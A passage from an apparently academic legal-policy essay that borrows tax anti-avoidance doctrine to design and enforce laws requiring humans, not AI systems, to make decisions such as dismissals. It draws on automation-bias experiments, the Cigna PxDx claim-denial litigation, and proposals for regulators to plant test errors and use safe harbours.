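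Recent experiments come close to the effects test because the researchers control whether the advice is right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, in which people answered reasoning questions designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and give confident wrong answers to others. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that, compared with having no chatbot, consulting it raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although it was wrong about half the time.

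Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that, in the experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If the two sets of trials were otherwise alike, at least 72.5% of the answers would have followed the chatbot whether its advice was right or wrong, because the shares that did not follow it (7.3% and 20.2%) total 27.5%. Under the proposed rule, the chatbot would then have decided roughly three-quarters of the answers people consulted it about.

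These people were solving puzzles with little at stake, so the figures may not carry over to managers who know their teams. Expertise seems to help a little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI supplied a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Those rates overstate the AI's influence because some people would have been wrong anyway, but people without AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

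These results give regulators good reason not to presume that a human who approves an AI's recommendation has judged it. They don't show that every reviewer approves recommendations without judging them, since people rejected at least a fifth of the wrong advice in each experiment.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known real example comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. The system checked each claim against the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and sent mismatches to one of Cigna's doctors for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said.

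Internal documents showed that doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, and estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. The company called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster.

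Patients sued Cigna in California, where the law limits delegation much as the invented dismissal statute does. Under that law, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as not medically necessary. The patients' insurance plans also promised that a medical director would make these decisions. Cigna replied that its medical directors did make them, using PxDx.

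Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reply on 31 March 2025 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He wrote that reading the plans to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with their plain language. He also thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm, so the patients had adequately alleged a breach of the California statute.

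The ruling helps clarify what "decide" means, but it does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a judge at this stage considers only whether the claims are plausible. Drozd had to take most of the allegations as true. Cigna won on one point that he could check against evidence, which was that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six patients, so those three could not sue over it. He also dismissed all six patients' claims for the benefits themselves, because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

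The parties still dispute the facts. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients' lawyers describe "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna says that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Another patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

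A regulator could have answered the main question much sooner by planting errors in the batches. It could have added a few dozen claims that met the coverage policy and counted how many the doctors sent back. If Cigna's account is right, the doctors had enough information to notice the errors.

### Hard cases

Suppose a manager who studies a file is right 85% of the time, the system is right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the system is right about nine times in ten. A manager who wants accurate decisions should therefore usually defer to it, and Wharton Executive Education accepts that deferring to a more accurate system can be rational. Under the effects test, however, the system decided every case in which she would have followed its recommendation whichever way it went.

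That verdict is harsh on a manager who thought about the case, and stricter than *Wood v Holden*, in which directors who followed advice still made the decision. But it suits a statute meant to keep power with humans, though not one meant mainly to ensure accuracy. A regulator can still tell sensible deference from inattention by planting obvious errors, such as a recommendation based on another employee's record. A manager who defers on close calls but reads the files would catch them.

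An AI system can also settle an outcome by choosing what the human sees. Suppose the software picks 1,000 of a firm's 20,000 employees and leaves the managers to choose whom to dismiss, without recommending anything. The regulator has no recommendation to reverse, but it can change the selection. It could add 50 employees whom the software left out, without marking them as additions. If managers dismiss nearly all of them too, people are losing their jobs because they are on the list. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on public services, similarly argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. At Cigna, the system automatically approved claims with the right codes, so doctors could correct a wrongful denial but not a wrongful payment.

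Managers might try to lower the system's measured influence by refusing recommendations at random. If they refused 10%, they would dismiss 90% of the people the system marks for dismissal and 10% of those it marks to keep, so its measured influence would fall from 100% to 80%. If they tossed a coin for every employee, its measured influence would be zero, even though no human had judged any of the employees.

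Low influence is therefore not enough to show that a human decided. The regulator also has to compare how often managers refuse wrong recommendations with how often they refuse correct ones. Managers who refused at random would refuse 10% of both. Birch's managers refuse 84% of the planted errors but hardly any of the other recommendations, which they could not do without looking at the files. AI providers, as well as employers, might encourage needless refusals. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU's rules may give providers a reason to design systems that push human overseers to overcorrect.

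Managers may also behave better when they know about a test. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. An announced inspection could have a similar effect for a week. If managers spend five minutes on each file that week and 40 seconds afterwards, the results reveal little about the other months. The regulator should therefore mix planted errors into the ordinary queue throughout the year, without telling the firm which files they are. If managers then read every file carefully because any of them might be a test, the statute has achieved its purpose.

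Even a well-run test describes a firm's process, not one person's dismissal. Alder's four catches may all have come from one careful manager. If so, an employee she dismissed could have had a human decision even though most of his colleagues did not.

### Requiring purpose, effects or both

An American taxpayer loses by failing either part of section 7701(o), while the Canadian GAAR applies only when there is both a tax purpose and an abusive result. For delegation limits, the choice between these two approaches matters most for firms that fail one test but not the other.

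| Firm | Wanted to escape the limit | Software settles the outcome | Breach if both are required | Breach if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed its process to get around the statute, and succeeded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slowly came to trust its software | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relabelled the output to escape, but its managers still judge every file | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bought software to save money, and its managers judge every file | No | No | No | No |

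Requiring both would excuse the firm that drifted. Letting either suffice would punish the firm that relabelled its output even though its managers did what the statute required. The first error is more serious if most firms adopt AI for ordinary commercial reasons.

Measurement mistakes add to the problem. Suppose each test detects 80% of the firms it should and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and the mistakes are independent. If a breach requires failing both tests, a regulator would catch 64% of the firms that deliberately and successfully evaded the statute, and wrongly accuse 0.25% of the firms that did neither. If failing either test is enough, it would catch 96% of the first group but wrongly accuse almost 10% of the second.

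If a statute requires a human to decide, effects alone should establish a breach, because the breach is that no human decided. The regulator should still confirm that the managers were not refusing at random. Evidence of purpose affects the penalty and can also help the regulator choose where to look. An email about avoiding the new law would be a good reason to send Alder the first 50 test files, though it would not prove that Alder's managers were rubber stamps.

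## Uncertainty, litigation costs and ways to limit them

A firm that wants to obey a delegation limit must decide how its managers will review dismissals before any judge has ruled on what counts as a review. If the limit is a broad test of purpose or effects, the firm may wait years for a ruling. Taxpayers face the same uncertainty under anti-avoidance doctrines, and tax authorities have tried several ways to reduce it.

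### When a standard is worth its cost

In Kaplow's analysis, the choice between rules and standards depends heavily on how often people will need to apply the law, because rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. Logue (2007), in *Optimal Tax Compliance and Penalties When the Law is Uncertain*, summarizes the economists' view that a rule makes sense when its application is frequent and fairly easy to define in advance.

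Suppose legislators must spend $2 million on research to write a good rule about reviewing dismissals. A standard would cost nothing to write but would add $200 in legal costs to the average dismissal. The rule becomes cheaper after 10,000 dismissals, which the firm in the example would reach by itself in about ten months. Governments decide whether to start a major military operation far less often, so a standard may be cheaper there. A rule also has to last, because legislators would have to keep paying for a new one if new software made the dismissal rule useless every six months.

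In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach gives a different reason for having a standard. A simple rule will give the wrong result for some unusual transactions. In many areas of law, drafters can ignore these transactions because they are rare. In tax, the wrong result makes the unusual transaction profitable, so advisers copy it until it is common and the legislature has to write another rule. If a vague anti-abuse rule supplements the simple ones, nobody can count on profiting from the gaps, and legislators can leave the simple rules unchanged.

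American experience is not very encouraging on this point. Logue counted 3,387 pages of tax code and 13,458 pages of regulations after American judges had been applying anti-avoidance doctrines for seventy years. Still, the idea suits the dismissal statute. Legislators could require managers to open each file and record a reason, and add a standard to cover firms that do this only as a formality. Without the standard, they would need more rules about relabelled outputs, divided systems and outside vendors.

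### Fair notice

People should be able to find out their duties before they are punished for breaching them. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the country's first GAAR largely for this reason, and American business groups made a similar argument in the Liberty Global case. Crowell & Moring report that AF&PA, a trade association, objected to strict-liability penalties for taxpayers who had relied in good faith on the express words of the code. Judge Eid, dissenting from the Tenth Circuit's refusal to rehear the case, wrote that the majority left too much to courts and the government "to provide necessary clarity to taxpayers".

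According to Cohen (2026), critics of the principal purpose test in tax treaties have compared its power in the hands of tax officials to the atomic bomb, the COVID-19 pandemic and Sauron's Ring. Law360's *General Avoidance Rules Cause More Problems, Study Says* reports that a study by the International Fiscal Association concluded that general anti-avoidance rules often do more harm than good.

Writing a doctrine into a statute may not make it clearer. Desloge (2020), in *Clarity or Confusion?*, argues that the American statute of 2010 increased uncertainty because Congress added a new layer to the old case law instead of replacing it. The courts in *Patel* and *Liberty Global* have since given two accounts of when the doctrine is relevant. BDO's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand on Economic Substance* suggests that the difference may matter less than it seems, since the government won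 both cases.

A vague standard can also be more predictable than its wording suggests. Yan and Alarie (2022), in *Chemoil*, describe a machine-learning model trained on 250 economic substance cases, each described by 25 factors. Three factors seemed particularly influential:

- whether the taxpayer expected a profit before tax
- whether it could have achieved its business aim with lower transaction costs
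- whether it traded at market value.

They applied the model to Chemoil, which had claimed tax credits for selling ethanol mixed with some gasoline. On the government's version of the facts, the model predicted with 83% confidence that the sales lacked economic substance. Alarie runs the company that makes the model, so he has an interest in its success. The prediction also depended on whose facts the court accepted, and the two sides disagreed about whether the economic substance doctrine applied and, if so, which version and how.

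A new delegation limit would start with no cases, so neither lawyers nor software could predict much from past rulings. Regulators could partly make up for this by publishing worked examples, as the ICO did for recruitment software.

### How the odds change a firm's choice

Logue imagines a taxpayer who cares only about money. His choice depends on the chance that the tax authority notices his position, the chance that he then loses, and the size of the penalty. The dismissal firm can make the same calculation. Its 40-second confirmations save 489 hours a month, which at $60 an hour is about $350,000 a year. Suppose a firm that loses must hand over this saving and pay a penalty on top. Its expected gain is

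$$S\,[1 - a\,q\,(1+p)]$$

where $S$ is the saving, $a$ is the chance of an inspection, $q$ is the chance of losing after one, and $p$ is the penalty as a share of the saving.

| Chance of inspection | Chance of losing | Penalty | Expected payment | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40% | $29,400 | $320,600 |
| 10% | 90% | 40% | $44,100 | $305,900 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | $147,000 | $203,000 |
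| 10% | 60% | 400% | $105,000 | $245,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 400% | $525,000 | −$175,000 |

The first two rows suggest that clearer law has little effect by itself. Even if better drafting raised the chance of losing from 60% to 90%, the firm would expect to pay less than $15,000 more a year. Inspecting half of all firms instead of a tenth would have a much larger effect. American audit rates vary widely. Logue reports that in 2005 the IRS audited 44% of corporations with more than $250 million in assets, but only 0.9% of individuals.

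The table also bases the penalty on the wrong amount. A company that avoids tax gains what the treasury loses, but the dismissal firm gains only its managers' time, while employees lose their jobs. Suppose careful review would have prevented ten wrongful dismissals a month, and each costs the employee $12,000. The harm would be $1.44 million a year, about four times what the firm saves.

Logue's solution is to charge taxpayers the harm divided by the chance of detection, whether or not they were at fault. If the firm lost, it would owe $14.4 million with a 10% chance of inspection and $2.88 million with a 50% chance.

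### Should legislators keep the law vague on purpose?

Some tax scholars have suggested that governments could use uncertainty to make people pay more, because a nervous taxpayer may report extra income to be safe. Lawsky (2013), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Tax Law*, distinguishes the dislike of risk from the dislike of unknown odds. Most people prefer a certain $100 to a coin flip that pays $50 or $150. Most also prefer that coin flip to a game with the same prizes but unknown odds. Taxpayers face unknown odds both of being audited and of losing an audit.

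In an experiment she cites, people who faced low fines and had only vague information about the chance of an audit reported almost as much income as people who faced high fines. But vagueness about audits is different from vagueness about duties, because taxpayers can know exactly what they owe without knowing when they will be audited.

According to TaxProf Blog's *Osofsky* (2011), Leigh Osofsky argues against deliberately uncertain tax law, which she thinks may lower reported tax and revenue. A vague law could do this by giving aggressive taxpayers a better excuse, which matters wherever a reasonable mistake reduces the penalty. Baker and Raskolnikov's model in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* suggests that uncertainty can hurt firms that are indifferent to risk as well as cautious ones, for instance when penalties rise with the aggressiveness of the firm's conduct.

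The experiment supports unannounced tests for delegation limits, but not an unclear statute. The regulator could publish what a manager has to do and keep secret which files contain planted errors.

### Years in court

Liberty Global carried out its transaction in December 2018, and the Tenth Circuit was still dealing with the dispute in August 2026. The Court of Appeal ruled on Development Securities' 2004 scheme in 2020. Even a ruling may not end a dispute. Meta is contesting its tax for 2017 to 2019 and accuses the IRS of seeking a "do-over" of a case decided in 2025, according to Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*.

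Unclear law appears to make disputes slower and more expensive. Daugherty, Stomberg and Williams (2024) cite 2022 research linking it to longer and costlier audits. Companies put up with this because so much money is at stake. Even Chemoil's case, far smaller than Liberty Global's, involved more than $6 million in credits and a penalty of over $4 million, according to Yan and Alarie.

An employee who has lost a few months' pay cannot afford a dispute on that scale. Cases about who really decided can be just as slow. The case against Cigna is due to go to trial about five years after the denials ProPublica described.

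AI companies, meanwhile, often replace their systems within months. If the dismissal firm updated its software every six months, it would go through about fifteen versions during a dispute as long as Liberty Global's. A ruling on the first version would still be useful if it covered things that change more slowly, such as how many files each manager has to review and whether she can refuse a recommendation without risking her job.

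### Many small decisions

Liberty Global's dispute concerned one large transaction, while the dismissal firm makes almost 12,000 small decisions a year. If each took half a day in a tribunal, one month's dismissals would fill 495 days of hearings. A regulator could instead test the system with 50 planted errors and judge the firm's process as a whole. HMRC similarly uses one panel opinion against many people who bought the same marketed tax scheme. Applying one opinion to many users is less reliable for software, since two firms can use the same score very differently.

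If the firm failed, the regulator could order new decisions for everyone dismissed since the firm last passed, but many of those people would already have moved away or taken worse jobs. Tax disputes are easier to correct because the loser can pay what it owes with interest. Money can only partly compensate a dismissed employee, and it cannot reverse a military strike.

The difference is a good reason to let a regulator suspend a process while the parties argue about it. A mistaken suspension costs the firm about $29,000 of managers' time a month, which the government could repay. If the regulator waits and the process turns out to be unlawful, another 990 people lose their jobs every month without a human decision.

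The firm also holds nearly all the evidence. Its logs record how long managers spent on each case, and its designers know what the screen showed, while employees see only a letter. Any measure to reduce uncertainty therefore has to give the regulator access to the system, or it will mostly help the firm.

### Advance rulings and expert panels

In an advance ruling, a tax authority tells a taxpayer how it will treat a planned transaction. This would be the simplest way to remove uncertainty, but according to the law firm Proskauer, the IRS will not rule on whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to particular facts. Proskauer adds that the IRS instructed examiners in 2022 to consider relevance before applying the two-part test, but that taxpayers cannot rely on this guidance. American companies therefore can't get a binding answer in advance to one of their most pressing questions.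 An authority has some reason to refuse, because planners learn from every favourable ruling how far they can go.

Rulings might work better for delegation limits, because a firm could request one ruling on a process that will cover thousands of dismissals, which spreads the cost. But the ruling is reliable only if the facts behind it are accurate. A firm might describe half-hour reviews in its application and then hire too few managers to carry them out. The regulator could make the ruling conditional on a maximum number of files per manager per day, and cancel it if managers start missing planted errors.

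Britain's GAAR panel offers cheaper guidance, since other taxpayers can learn from its published opinions. Its record is mixed because it has mostly seen easy cases. A panel on AI decisions would have to work much faster. It would also need powers the British panel lacks, because it could not judge a review process from the two sides' papers alone. Engineers on the panel could run a test, and people who have managed staff could assess whether the files contained enough information to judge a dismissal.

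### Disclosure and the burden of proof

Tax authorities can also require people to report suspicious arrangements. In the United States, the IRS publishes a list of transactions it considers abusive, and taxpayers who use one must report it. Disclosure helped the IRS find investors during the tax shelter wave.

*When the IRS Prefers Not to* criticises the IRS for listing transactions when it should write regulations. The article accepts that listing discourages aggressive deals in the short term, but argues that it slows the development of the law and leaves honest planners unsure where they stand. Clear rules invite new planning, but the article considers that the lesser evil.

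New York City's AI disclosure law depends in practice on the firm's opinion of its own software. A better rule would apply to any software that scores, ranks or recommends people for dismissal. The firm would report the vendor, the number of recommendations, the share confirmed and the median time per case. The regulator could use these figures to choose which firms to test.

Shifting the burden of proof is a stronger measure. The early Cowx and Kerr estimates suggest that a GAAR has more effect where the taxpayer bears some of the burden, though the comparison depends heavily on Japan. The case for shifting the burden is better for delegation limits than for tax, because the firm controls the records.

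But a firm that has to prove its managers thought about each case will produce paperwork to show it. Desloge cites the tax scholar Joseph Bankman's criticism that business-purpose tests lead taxpayers to create false or misleading documents. The dismissal firm could have its software write a plausible reason under every confirmation.

The burden of proof could shift in two stages. The regulator would first have to show a sign of trouble, such as a median review time too short to read the file or a high rate of missed planted errors. The firm would then have to prove that its managers had really considered refusing. It could do so by passing a second test supervised by the regulator. Such a test would be harder to fake than written reasons, and a small firm with poor records but careful managers could still clear itself.

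### Penalties without fault

Logue prefers penalties that do not depend on fault, partly because investigating fault is expensive. He illustrates the idea with a man who can make $75 before tax from a deal that will cost him either $100 in tax or nothing. If the authority is certain to examine the deal and charges only the unpaid tax, the man should go ahead when his chance of winning exceeds 25%, because his expected tax is then less than $75. With a 30% chance, for example, his expected tax is $70, so going ahead is sensible even if a court later rejects his position.

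Adding a 40% penalty would raise the threshold to about 46%, so he would give up some worthwhile deals. If the authority examined only half of such deals, however, even the 40% penalty would be too small. His expected payment could never exceed

$$0.5 \times 140 = 70 \text{ dollars}$$

and he would go ahead even if he was sure to lose in court. The right penalty therefore depends on how likely the authority is to notice.

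Logue assumes that courts always interpret the law correctly and that the legislature has chosen the best policy, and he admits that neither is realistic. Both assumptions would be especially doubtful in the first years of a new limit on delegation. Firms' complaint that they lacked fair notice would also be strongest if a vague new law carried severe penalties.

Regular testing makes the choice easier. A tax authority may never notice a scheme buried in a long return, but a regulator that planted errors at every large firm each year would find most rubber-stamping. It could then keep fines close to the harm done instead of multiplying them by ten to make up for firms it never inspected.

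### The two-minute safe harbour

A safe harbour is a stated set of conditions that guarantees compliance to whoever meets them. It gives firms the most certainty, but also the clearest target. Suppose the regulator announces that a human has decided any dismissal for which a manager kept the file open for at least two minutes. A conscientious firm would need about 33 hours a month for 1,000 recommendations, instead of the 11 hours that 40-second confirmations take.

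A less conscientious firm could let each manager open 20 files at once. All 20 timers would run out together, so 50 batches would take 100 minutes of waiting, plus the time spent clicking. The firm would spend less time on its dismissals than before and have a guarantee that they were lawful. A firm that used to give each file half an hour might also cut its reviews to two minutes, since the other 28 minutes would no longer bring any legal benefit.

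The regulator could ban multiple windows, but then a manager could look at her phone while the timer ran. Each new condition would add to the rules that Weisbach hoped a standard would make unnecessary.

Planners can also build schemes out of protected steps, as Liberty Global tried to do with ordinary corporate transactions. A firm could likewise have a manager spend two minutes on every file while its software hid the information that might lead the manager to refuse.

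A safe harbour based on results would be harder to abuse. The regulator could protect firms whose managers catch at least 80% of planted errors and rarely refuse correct recommendations. Managers would have to read the files to pass, and each firm could choose how to get them to do so.

Luck would still affect the results. With 50 planted errors, a firm whose managers catch 85% over the long run would fall short of the 80% mark about 12% of the time, while a firm whose managers catch 70% would reach it about 8% of the time. With 200 planted errors, the chance of either wrong result would fall to about 2% or less. That many test files would be a small burden for a firm with 12,000 recommendations a year, but not for one with 100.

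Small firms may need a simpler condition, and Canada's GAAR suggests how to limit the damage one could do. Under the GAAR, relying on published guidance can spare a taxpayer the penalty but not the tax. If the two-minute rule worked the same way, a firm that followed it would avoid fines but could still be ordered to review its dismissals properly. The firm would then gain much less by opening 20 windows at once.
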